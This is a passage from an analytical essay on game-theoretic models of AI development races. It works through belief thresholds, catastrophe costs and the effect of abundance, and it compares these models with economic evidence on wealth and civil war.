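Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region", where each player deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects deploying to leave it worse off. For example, if I = 10, d = 0.2, D = 1,000 and w = 1, players deploy once V passes 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks only above 262.5. A worse catastrophe raises the second threshold but not the first, so it widens the region.

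The algebra is right, but it leaves out the case where neither player deploys, as did the British memo about the railway to Seistan. Tan defends the omission by arguing that once a race has begun, the rival accelerates by default. This is equivalent to setting p to zero in the belief threshold.

Suppose instead that both players get 0 if neither deploys, and that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to come first. Then x is the negative of the payoff from leading, and y is half of what remains when the payoff from following is subtracted from the payoff from leading. Both x and y are positive throughout the suicide region, so the game there is a stag hunt.

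| Value of AGI, V | p* with D = 1,000 | p* with D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 400 | none (racing always better) | 0.63 |

A worse catastrophe deters a player who thinks the rival might wait. At V = 200, doubling D cuts the required confidence that the rival will wait from 60 percent to 23 percent. A larger prize raises the required confidence, and a large enough prize takes the players out of the suicide region because racing alone becomes worth the risk.

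Tan also considers a player who believes its own safety standards are better than its rival's. This player wants to deploy first to prevent a less careful deployment, so a worse catastrophe strengthens its incentive to race. If it estimates its own risk at 20 percent and its rival's at 30 percent, the difference adds 100 to that incentive when D is 1,000. The prize would have to grow by 125 to add the same amount.

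Tan proposes two remedies: making the leader liable for unsafe deployment, and sharing the prize. The suicide region closes when enough of the prize goes to the follower. In the example, setting the two thresholds equal puts the required share at about 49 percent. The size of the prize has no effect on this figure, so however much there is to share, the division has to be almost equal. (Tan's proof gives a condition for the region that includes V, but V doesn't appear in either of the thresholds that it compares.)

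Tan contrasts this model with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon about the choice players face before a race begins. As Tan summarises their result, cooperation becomes stable when the cost of misalignment risk exceeds the first-mover advantage, which is the gap between winning and coming second. Abundance would therefore make cooperation harder only if it widened that gap. If it made the winner and the runner-up richer by the same amount, the condition wouldn't change.

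### When a disaster costs only the prize

If the loss from a catastrophe is fixed, it matters less as the prize grows. In many models, a disaster instead destroys only what the players have won or would have won, so the size of the prize often doesn't affect the result.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple model in which two developers need a number of rounds to reach AI supremacy. The first to finish wins a prize B, and each round also brings a smaller benefit b. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of safety and work s times as fast, but with probability p_r they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained. In the simulations, 100 developers play this game in pairs and tend to copy others who do better.

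Han and colleagues find that when the prize per round is much larger than b, safe development is better for everyone if

p_r > 1 − 1/s,

but developers tend to adopt it only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Safe play is risk dominant only past the second limit. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between these limits, developers would do better if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

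Neither formula contains B, and the payoffs show why. When b is negligible, two safe developers each expect half of the prize. A lone unsafe developer always wins, and its prize arrives s times as fast, so per round it earns (1 − p_r)·s times what a safe winner would. As multiples of the prize per round, the payoffs are

R = 1/2

T = (1 − p_r)·s

S = 0

P = (1 − p_r)·s/2.

All four payoffs are multiples of the prize, so doubling the prize doubles each of them. The sum test, R + S > T + P, gives the formula that Han and colleagues report. If racing brought no gain in speed (s = 1), the required risk would be two-thirds, the same figure the capture model gave for a winner who takes everything.

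In this model, the size of the prize stops mattering only once it outweighs the benefits of each round. Safe developers do well even at a risk of 60 percent when supremacy is far off and the per-round benefits dominate, but unsafe developers take over at the same risk when the prize dominates. Han and colleagues vary the length of the race and keep the prize, B, fixed. Since the result depends on the prize per round, a much larger B should have much the same effect as a much shorter race. Greater abundance would first push developers towards unsafe work, then make no further difference once the prize dominated.

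### How fast profits grow with capability

Models of AI races also differ in whether players can respond to each other during the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, developers decide only once how much safety to give up to finish first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can change their speed at any moment.

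A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability A′, earns profits at the rate

exp(α·A − β·A′).

Here α measures how steeply a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β, which is smaller, measures how steeply that profit falls with the rival's capability.

Each of two firms can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1, while the level that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below that level. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means advancing at speed 1, and pacing means advancing at speed g.

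Two comparisons show when pacing can last. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm races instead of pacing against a rival that will race anyway, its own profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. The paper's main theorem uses these two quantities as cutoffs for the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive during a race. (If the hazard changes as the race goes on, the theorem uses a constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

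- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer racing, and they can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and permanent racing is worth 0.34, so both firms prefer pacing. But in an example with these values, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, a tiny loss but enough to keep the leader racing.

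The effect of a larger prize depends on how it enters the profit function. If AI makes profits a thousand times larger at every level of capability, every value above rises by the same factor and the cutoffs don't move, because the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. According to the paper, pacing would be easier if the firms also bore some of society's losses. But if that extra loss were a fixed amount, larger profits would make it matter less.

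If abundance instead makes profits rise more steeply with capability, both cutoffs go up. Raising α from 2 to 3 moves them to 1 and 1.5. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms could sustain either pacing or racing before the change, and afterwards they can only race. (If the hazard varies, a higher α also changes its effective rate, so the result is less clean.)

Weaker rivalry has a mixed effect. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, the lower cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the upper one stays at 1. The firms are less likely to be stuck in a race that both dislike, partly because racing together has become more attractive. Faster safety progress helps more clearly. Raising g to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and at a hazard of 0.9 permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the paper g is fixed, but greater wealth could favour pacing if it raised g by funding better safety research.

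The model has no belief threshold, but a version with hidden progress lets us calculate one. In that version, a firm sees its rival's new systems only when the rival deploys them, after a lag. A firm that paces can be deceived for the length of the lag before it starts racing too. If each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees the other racing, the threshold p* is 0.42 with a lag of 0.1 time units and 0.63 with a lag of 0.2, given α = 2 and a constant hazard of 0.9.

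| Change in the prize (lag of 0.1) | p* | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| All profits multiplied by 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| α raised from 2 to 2.2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Only the last change affects restraint. A 10 percent increase in α is enough to end restraint's risk dominance, while a thousandfold increase in all profits has no effect.

### Profits already in hand

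Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), explains this result more directly. It studies two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. Once a firm stops, it can't start again. In the model, developing more advanced technology creates the danger and using existing technology is safe, so a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built.

Each firm weighs the proportional increase in profits from continuing a moment longer against the hazard, which is the chance that doing so loses all future profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the proportional gain, calculated as if the rival had stopped, falls to the hazard.

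In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize that starts at size A₀. The prize grows with a firm's own technology at rate β, and γ measures how strongly a technological lead affects the shares. When the firms are level, the proportional gain is β + γ/2, which does not depend on A₀. With β = 0.3, γ = 1 and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the latest point at which the firms stop is about 3.5. Multiplying A₀ by a thousand does not change that point, but raising β to 0.6 moves it to about 4.3, and raising γ to 2 instead moves it to about 4.7. Again, the stopping point depends more on how steeply the rewards rise and how sharply firms compete for them than on how large the rewards are.

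A second example, in which firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their costs, is more favorable to abundance. Fudenberg and Koh find that a larger market makes these firms stop *earlier*, because when margins are healthy, a further cut in costs adds proportionally less to profits. In their example with a constant hazard of 0.5, firms in a market of size 5 continue to about 0.59. By their formula, firms in a market of size 9 or more don't start at all.

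The difference is that the larger market increases profits that the firms would earn without further development, which gives them something to protect whether or not they win. Wealth that arrives only through further development has no such effect. A society that had already become rich from safe AI might therefore be more cautious about the next step than one that expected to become rich by taking it. But this holds only if the next step is a modest improvement on what the players have. If they expect another thousandfold expansion, the proportional gain is as large as ever.

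The assumption that danger ends when development stops also matters. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where existing systems stay dangerous. A firm would then compare its proportional gain with the hazard's growth rather than the hazard's level, since it faces the existing danger whether or not it continues developing. A severe but constant danger therefore couldn't stop the race. Firms would also have less reason to hold back because they would have less future profit to protect.

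### How much trust a joint stop requires

*Racing to Ruin* also has a version about trust, the closest any of these models comes to the belief threshold. Each firm thinks its rival is rational with probability p and otherwise a "crazy type" that never stops. News that a firm has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. Profits have the same exponential form as before, and the hazard is high enough that each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did too.

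Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. With an average delay of two time units, their formulas give the following values per unit of current profit:

| Course of events | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop at once | 10 |
| The rival stops, and the firm races until it hears the news | 5.45 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops on hearing the news | 3.24 |
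| Neither firm ever stops | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

Suppose all rational firms are meant to stop on a set date. A firm can stop then, or keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. In the notation of the two-by-two game, R = 10, T = 5.45, P = 1.18 and S = 0.74, so x = 4.55, y = 0.44 and p* = 0.087. The firm should stop if it believes there is at least an 8.7 percent chance that its rival is rational.

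Stopping first without an agreed date takes more trust, because the rival keeps racing until it hears the news. It beats racing forever if the chance of a rational rival is above 17.4 percent. These two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

- **Low trust** (here, below 8.7 percent): neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and the disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate trust** (8.7 to 17.4 percent): in one equilibrium rational firms stop immediately, and in another nobody ever stops.
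- **High trust** (above 17.4 percent): rational firms can still stop immediately, and the probability that two rational firms both race forever is limited in every equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh give an upper bound of (ℓ̄/ℓ)² on the probability that two rational firms never stop, where ℓ is the odds that a rival is rational, p/(1 − p), and ℓ̄ is the value of those odds at the upper threshold. In the example, ℓ̄ is 0.21. If a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or crazy, ℓ is 1 and the probability is at most about 4 percent.

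Faster news makes stopping first safer, which lowers the upper threshold. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, so each firm is more tempted to let the other stop first, which raises the lower threshold. As news speeds up, firms at some levels of trust lose the joint stop and regain it only when news becomes much faster still. If news travels fast enough, the intermediate zone disappears.

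Both thresholds are far below one half because, in the model, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. Firms that stop keep their profits forever and face no more danger. Abundance has little to do with the low thresholds, since all the values are multiples of current profit and a thousandfold increase in profits changes neither threshold. But if profits rise faster with capability, both thresholds go up.

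| α | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 percent | 17 percent |
| 0.7 | 19 percent | 32 percent |
| 0.9 | 51 percent | 59 percent |

At α = 0.9, stopping on an agreed date is no longer risk dominant, although the firms would still much prefer it to a race. The value of stopping together is 10 in every row, so only the value of continuing has changed, whether one firm races or both do.

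### The models compared

The models differ on whether a larger prize is harmful or neutral, mostly because they make different assumptions about the loss from a disaster. A fixed loss suits a player who values survival for its own sake, because the player has only one life to lose, however rich they expected to become. A loss equal to the forgone profits suits a firm that cares only about profits. Real decision-makers presumably care about both, so scaling up the whole prize would probably raise their thresholds somewhat. None of the models gives a reason to expect lower thresholds, unless the players would receive the extra wealth without winning or developing further.

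The last column of the table follows from each model's payoffs or conditions. The papers don't report these results, except for the effect of market size in *Racing to Ruin*.

| Model | What a disaster costs the players | Published result | Effect of a larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | A fixed amount, C | A high enough C makes a joint pause stable | Raises p*, and can raise it above one half unless the loser gets about three-quarters of what the winner gets |
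| Tan | A fixed amount, D | D doesn't deter players who compare only leading and following | Raises p* if both players could also wait |
| Abraham, Kavner and Moon | The cost of misalignment | Cooperation is stable if that cost exceeds the first-mover advantage | Harmful if it widens the gap between first and second |
| Han and colleagues | What the unsafe developer has gained | Safe play is risk dominant if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s) | Harmful until the prize dominates other benefits, then neutral |
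| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | All future profits | The hazard cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Neutral if all profits rise in proportion, harmful if they rise more steeply with capability |
| Fudenberg and Koh | All future profits | Firms stop when the hazard exceeds the proportional gain, and three zones of trust follow when rivals may be crazy | Neutral if all profits rise in proportion, harmful if they rise more steeply, helpful if the extra profits need no further development |

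## Evidence from conflicts over wealth

Nobody can test these models against completed AI races, but economists have plenty of data on a similar question about civil war. They have asked whether a richer society fights less because its people have more to lose, or more because there is more to seize.

### Two effects of greater wealth

The *opportunity cost* of fighting is what people give up to fight. If farm wages rise, an armed group finds it harder to recruit farm workers, and violence should fall. *Rapacity* has the opposite effect. If the wealth a victor could seize grows, so does the reward for fighting, and violence should rise. In the two-by-two game, opportunity cost works mainly through R, the payoff from keeping the peace, and rapacity works through T, the payoff from attacking alone.

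Most formal work on the subject starts from the contest model, which Blattman and Miguel (2009), in *Civil War*, a survey of the field, call its workhorse. Two sides divide their resources between producing and fighting. If they field G₁ and G₂ fighters, side 1 wins with probability

G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ),

where m measures how much a larger force improves the odds. Take the simplest case, m = 1. Suppose that winning is worth Z and that each fighter costs a wage w, which is what the fighter would have earned in peacetime. Side 1 then adds fighters until one more would raise its expected winnings by exactly w. If the two sides are equal, that happens when Z/(4G) = w, so each side fields

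G = Z / (4w).

Doubling the wage halves the number of fighters (the opportunity cost effect) and doubling the prize doubles it (the rapacity effect), so the number stays the same if growth doubles both. Blattman and Miguel credit James Fearon with observing that the two effects can cancel out this way, for example when a state's revenue comes entirely from taxes on its citizens' incomes. For the same reason, p* stays fixed when all four payoffs grow by the same factor.

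A second family of models treats war as a failure of bargaining. Padró i Miquel and Chassang explain in *Mutual Fears and Civil War* that a bigger prize in these models gives each side more incentive to fight. Like the first family, these models don't predict that wealth brings peace.

### Lasting growth and bad years

Yet poor countries do have more civil wars. Blattman and Miguel call this correlation one of the most robust in the literature. Countries near the bottom of the world income distribution have several times as many wars as those in the top quarter. A popular explanation is that poor people have little to lose by fighting.

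Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, examine this explanation in a formal model. They conclude that it doesn't account for the link between poverty and war, but that it does explain why civil wars tend to break out after a country's income suddenly falls.

A simplified version of the model shows why. Two groups each hold half of a country. This year's output is H, and all later years together are worth F. The groups can pay each other to keep the peace, but neither can commit to not attacking. A war cuts this year's output in half, because people who are fighting aren't farming, and the winner gets the whole country for good. A group that strikes first wins with probability 0.52, and if both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning.

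Each group gets (H + F)/2 if both keep the peace and 0.52·(H/2 + F) if it strikes first. Peace is better as long as F is less than 12 times H. When F is more than 12 times H, no payment can keep the peace, because each group would demand more than half of the total.

The belief threshold also depends only on the ratio of F to H. Working out the four payoffs gives

p* = 0.04 + 0.08·F/H

for ratios below 12. The numbers here are only illustrative.

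| Situation | This year's output, H | Value of later years, F | Peace | Striking first | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 900 | 500 | 494 | 0.76 |
| Thousandfold growth, now and later | 100,000 | 900,000 | 500,000 | 494,000 | 0.76 |
| Very good year | 200 | 900 | 550 | 520 | 0.40 |
| Bad year | 80 | 900 | 490 | 489 | 0.94 |
| Very bad year | 60 | 900 | 480 | 484 | none (attacking always better) |
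| Tenfold growth, but only later | 100 | 9,000 | 4,550 | 4,706 | none (attacking always better) |

Lasting growth multiplies both the spoils of fighting and what each side gives up to fight by the same factor, so it doesn't change the incentive to fight. A bad year strengthens that incentive because it reduces what each side gives up by fighting now but hardly changes the spoils, most of which lie in the future. A good year weakens the incentive because each side has more to give up, while the spoils again hardly change.

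The last row most resembles the AI case, though it isn't about civil war. Governments and companies expect enormous wealth later, but a conflict now would disrupt today's economy. In this model, that expectation has the same effect as a bad harvest. If the value of the future rises by just over a third, attacking becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. This assumes that the winner captures all of the new wealth.

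Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that mutual fear makes bad years more dangerous when each side has only imperfect private information about the economy. The table roughly illustrates how this could happen. In the bad year, peace is still slightly better than striking first, but a group needs to be 94 percent confident that the other side will keep the peace. Their companion paper, *Mutual fear and civil war* (2008), connects this to Jervis's security dilemma. A group that mobilises gives up its peacetime income, but it can seize resources and protect itself from attack, so even a group with no wish to conquer may mobilise out of fear.

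If lasting wealth makes no difference, something else must explain why poor countries have more wars. War itself causes poverty, as Blattman and Miguel stress. Another possible explanation is that the state's reach is weak in poor countries, which Holtermann (2012) contrasts with the opportunity cost explanation in *Explaining the Development–Civil War Relationship*. On this view, richer countries are more peaceful because rebels are less likely to succeed, not because potential rebels have more to lose by fighting.

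The evidence on sudden falls in income is less settled than the theory suggests. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti (2004) used variation in rainfall to isolate changes in growth that war couldn't have caused. They found that in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by one half. Ciccone, in a comment on the paper, objected that the result came from wars two years after unusually high rainfall, rather than one year after low rainfall, and that rainfall and conflict were unrelated in later data.

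### Coffee and oil in Colombia

World commodity prices allow a cleaner comparison than rainfall, which changes many things at once. The prices of two commodities can change incomes in two parts of the same country, while a local war has little influence on either price.

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used this approach to study the civil war in Colombia, whose two largest exports were coffee and oil. Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so its price affects what ordinary workers earn. Producing oil takes little labour, and much of the revenue reaches local governments, where armed groups can steal or extort it. If both effects are real, a higher coffee price should reduce violence in coffee-growing areas, and a higher oil price should increase violence in oil-producing areas.

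The data cover about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Dube and Vargas compared changes in violence within each municipality over time, and tested whether a change in a commodity's world price had a larger effect in places that depended more on it. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between municipalities, such as mountainous terrain, and of any change that affected the whole country equally.

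The two prices did move violence in opposite directions. In a 2008 draft of the study, Dube and Vargas estimated the effects as follows:

| Price change | Effect on violence compared with other municipalities |
|---|---|
| Coffee down 68 percent, 1997–2003 | 4 percent more guerrilla attacks, 7 percent more paramilitary attacks, 8 percent more clashes, 6 percent more casualties |
| Oil up 137 percent, 1998–2005 | 13 percent more paramilitary attacks |

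Wages fell in the coffee areas, which would have made recruits cheaper. Municipal revenue rose in the oil areas, giving armed groups more to take. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural resource sectors.

This is good evidence that the source of wealth matters, and it would be hard to explain with any theory in which wealth by itself either reduces or increases violence. But the effects are modest given how large the price changes were. They are also relative, so they show that violence rose more in some municipalities than in others, but not how much the price changes added to the war as a whole. And Colombia had been at war for decades before the data begin, so the study is about the intensity of fighting in an existing war.

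### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Researchers have produced around 350 quantitative studies of commodity prices and conflict, and prominent ones have opposing results. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined 46 natural experiments with designs like the Colombian one and found that, on average, price changes made no difference to the likelihood of conflict.

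However, the average combines opposite effects. When Blair and colleagues separated the commodities, higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it, as in Colombia. Higher prices for minerals that people dig by hand also increased conflict. Digging these minerals takes a great deal of labour, so if labour were all that mattered, higher prices should have reduced conflict, as with coffee. But an armed group can occupy a mine or tax the road leading out of it, so how easily someone can take the proceeds seems to matter more.

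Several studies of Africa support the opportunity cost effect at the local level. *Farming or Fighting?* (Fjelde 2015) matched maps of crop production to world prices and found that a fall in the value of local crops substantially raised the risk of violence. *External Shocks, Internal Shots* (Berman and Couttenier) also found more conflict where local income had fallen, but the relationship was weaker in places far from the main seaports.

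The evidence is much weaker at the level of whole countries. Berman and Couttenier found that income shocks had no significant effect on whether a conflict broke out, though they did affect where it started. Bazzi and Blattman, in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found no effect of export prices on new conflicts, even for large shocks in high-risk countries. Rising prices tended to shorten existing wars and make them less deadly, which counts against the idea that richer states attract more attempts to capture those states.

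Money also seems to matter more in some political settings than in others. *A Conditional Model of Local Income Shock and Civil Conflict* (Buhaug, Croicu and colleagues, 2021), a global study of ethnic groups, found that lost income led to violence mainly when people could connect it to a grievance they already had.

The distinction between crops and oil has held up fairly well, but mostly as an account of where and how much people fight. The commodity studies have found the least about whether a contest starts in the first place, which is the question in the race model.

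### How much of this applies to AI

The Colombian result supports asking who could take the wealth in any forecast of AI abundance, which is the question the capture share w addresses. The same doubling of income could reduce violence in a coffee town and increase it in an oil town.

Some of the wealth from AI might resemble coffee. An economy that depends on millions of skilled people and on suppliers in many countries is hard to seize intact, since much of its value disappears if those people stop cooperating. Data centres, power stations and mines are more like oil wells, because few people work in them and whoever controls the site controls most of the income. If advanced AI replaced most human labour, more of the economy would presumably resemble oil, the kind of wealth that armed groups in Colombia fought over.

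The opportunity cost effect is harder to apply to AI. A coffee picker who joins an armed group stops picking coffee, so higher wages give him more to lose by fighting. An AI company can keep producing while it races, expects to get rich by racing, and may fund the race by selling better products. It could still lose something by racing, such as trade with its rival or access to shared technology, but it doesn't have to choose between working and fighting, as people do in the contest model. The evidence that greater wealth reduces conflict therefore applies less well to AI than the evidence that it increases conflict.

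None of these estimates can be used as an AI payoff. A 13 percent rise in paramilitary attacks does not measure T for a government that expects to win a race to superintelligence. The price changes in these studies are also tiny compared with a thousandfold expansion, and the people responding to them are mostly local commanders and potential recruits.

The biggest difference is that the winner of a civil war usually has a country left to rule, while an AI race could destroy everything for both sides. In the capture model, greater abundance could favour restraint only because a race might destroy that abundance, so studies of coffee and oil can't test the strongest part of Drexler's argument.

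Adding that risk to the simplified civil war model greatly changes its result. In the row with tenfold growth later, striking first was better than peace whatever the other side did. If war also had a 3.4 percent chance of leaving both sides with nothing, peace would again be better for a group that trusted its rival completely. With a 10 percent chance, p* would be 0.34, and peace would be risk dominant. But the same 10 percent risk without the extra growth would give a p* of 0.24, so peace would be risk dominant here because of the possible catastrophe and despite the expected wealth.

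## Whether a threshold below one half is enough

Suppose abundance lowers the belief threshold p* to 0.45. A player that puts the chance of its rival restraining at 30 percent should still race, because 30 percent is below the threshold. Greater wealth can lower the confidence a player needs without making the player more confident that its rival will restrain.

Risk dominance is therefore weak evidence of what players will do unless there is a reason to expect their beliefs to be near one half, or some other reason they would reach the risk-dominant equilibrium.

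### Why one half might matter

The simplest reason a player might start from even odds is that it has no idea what its rival will do. This is a weak reason for AI developers, who know a good deal about their rivals' spending, plans and past conduct.

A better argument starts from the fact that players never know their payoffs exactly. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proves that, in games with two players and two options, a vanishingly small amount of private uncertainty about payoffs forces rational players into the risk-dominant equilibrium. The one-half benchmark follows from the proof, so we don't have to assume it.

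A small game shows how the proof works. Two developers each get 1 if both restrain. A developer that restrains alone gets 0, and one that races gets s whatever the other does. So x = 1 − s, y = s, and p* = s. Each developer has its own estimate of s, which may be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, and their errors are independent. Before making these estimates, both thought s could lie anywhere in a wide range that extends below 0 and above 1.

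1. A developer whose estimate is above 1 races, because it expects racing to pay more than even joint restraint.
2. A developer whose estimate is exactly 1 knows that its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. There is at least an even chance that the rival races, so restraint is worth at most one half, while racing is worth about 1. This developer races too, and so does one whose estimate is slightly lower.
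3. Both developers can work this out. If everyone with an estimate above 0.99 races, a developer at exactly 0.99 again faces at least an even chance of a racing rival, and it races as well.
4. The cut-off keeps falling as long as racing is worth more than one half, so it stops at 0.5.
5. The same reasoning runs upwards from estimates below 0, where restraint is better whatever the rival does, and it also stops at 0.5.

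Each developer therefore restrains if its estimate of s is below one half and races if the estimate is above one half. A developer with an estimate of 0.60 knows that s is between 0.59 and 0.61, and so that both would do much better by restraining together. It races anyway, because it can't rule out that its rival thinks that it thinks, and so on through a long chain, that s is above 1. A companion paper, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), traces the result to this lack of common knowledge. Making the errors smaller lengthens the chain, but the chain still reaches values of s above 1.

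If real players reasoned like this, a fall in p* from 0.55 to 0.45 would reduce how confident each must be that the other will restrain. It would also lead both to restrain and to expect the other to do so.

### What the argument assumes

The proof requires players to think it possible that racing is better whatever the rival does, and also possible that restraint is better whatever the rival does. For AI, the first is easy to imagine, since a low enough risk of catastrophe is usually sufficient, but the second is harder. In the linear capture model, a race is equally dangerous whether one side races or both do. Restraining while the rival races therefore never makes the world safer, so y is positive at every risk short of certain catastrophe.

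The argument therefore works in only one direction. The chain that starts from the racing end still rules out restraint wherever racing is risk dominant. No chain starts from the restraint end, so joint racing remains an equilibrium even where restraint is risk dominant. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a second racer does add to the danger, and pausing is better whatever the rival does once a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. If players took seriously the possibility that a catastrophe is that bad, a chain could start from the restraint end too.

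The chain is also long. With errors of at most 0.01, each step lowers the cut-off by less than 0.02, so getting from 1 to one half takes more than 25 steps, and every step relies on the rival having followed all the earlier ones. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited his hunters with much less rationality than this, describing them as people who hardly thought about the next day.

Shared information can also undo the result. AI developers see many of the same benchmark results and forecasts, and if these are precise enough, each developer can predict its rival's estimate without relying on its own. Yildiz derives a condition for this case in *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Applied to the small game, the condition implies that if the public estimate of s has a standard error of 0.1, the private estimates need a standard error below about 0.035 to guarantee a single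 outcome. With rougher private estimates, joint restraint and joint racing can both be outcomes.

The limit of one half also depends on the kind of uncertainty. The proof covers uncertainty about a fact that affects both players, such as how dangerous a race would be. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with a forest in which each hunter may separately come across a hare. The AI equivalent might be a private breakthrough that makes racing irresistible to the developer that has it. If each of two developers has an independent 5 percent chance of such a breakthrough, the limit no longer applies, and joint restraint can remain an equilibrium among developers without a breakthrough for any s up to 0.95. Van Damme and Carlsson think which kind of uncertainty applies depends on the context, and an AI race plausibly involves both.

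### Coordinating on the better equilibrium

Many game theorists would say that rational players shouldn't end up in an equilibrium they both dislike. One defence of this view draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would talk each other into the better equilibrium. They both know this, so they can choose it without talking.

If that is right, restraint doesn't need abundance. Once R is greater than P, making it larger adds nothing, even if p* is 0.95.

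Van Damme and Carlsson reply with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, whom you can't contact, accepts a similar bet, but you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is clearly the better equilibrium, but the threshold is 0.9, and Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first. It's hard to disagree, and the example seems to count against payoff dominance as a general rule, though less so when the threshold is 0.55.

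Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in 1988, but they didn't rely on communication to bring it about. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) quotes their warning that free communication "in itself may not help". Harsanyi and Selten thought that a theorist who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to build it into the definition of rationality from the start. Defining rationality this way gives no reason to expect real rivals to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

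Harsanyi later dropped the idea. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one as the solution. Harsanyi changed his mind because of an argument by Robert Aumann about promises, which also bears directly on what AI companies say about slowing down.

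### How people play

Experiments give risk dominance only partial support. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had 70 students play sixteen stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. If both players in a pair chose the cooperative option, each earned 90 points, and if neither did, each earned 60. The other two payoffs varied. These are some of the results:

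| T | S | p* | Cooperative choices in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 97 percent |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 80 percent |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 57 percent |
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 84 percent |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 40 percent |
| 65 | 30 | 0.55 | 36 percent |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 50 percent |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 9 percent |

Cooperation generally becomes more common as the threshold falls, but it does not jump at one half. At a threshold of 0.47, cooperation is risk dominant, yet most subjects chose the safe option. That choice paid better because only 40 percent of the others cooperated.

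Cooperation was far less common in the game with a threshold of 0.43 than in the one with a threshold of 0.44. In the 0.43 game, cooperating alone left a player with 10 points instead of 40, so perhaps people consider the size of the loss as well as the ratio of x to y. The same payoffs can also lead to very different results, since one group of subjects in the 0.43 game reached more than 90 percent cooperation while another fell below 20 percent.

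Dal Bó and colleagues also collected data from eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects. Where cooperation wasn't risk dominant, by the eighth round some groups cooperated fully and others not at all. Subjects also cooperated more when they played one game at a time instead of sixteen. In one game played this way, with a threshold of 0.62, cooperation grew with experience and reached high levels.

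In the linear capture model with a capture share of 0.52, an abundance of 1,000 lowers p* from 0.64 to 0.46. These experiments suggest that a change of that size would make restraint more likely, perhaps much more likely, but would not guarantee it. The subjects were students playing with strangers for a few dollars, and they couldn't talk to each other but had many chances to learn.

### When one side is ahead

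Mutual restraint can be risk dominant even if one player is reluctant. For unequal players, the condition is x₁·x₂ > y₁·y₂, which is equivalent to their thresholds adding up to less than one. In the linear capture model with w = 0.5 and the same numbers as before, suppose one player is ahead and would win a joint race 80 percent of the time. The leader's loss from restraining alone, y, is 28.8, because it gives up a probable win for a certain defeat. The laggard's is only 7.2, because it would probably have lost anyway. For both players, x is 10 + A/20.

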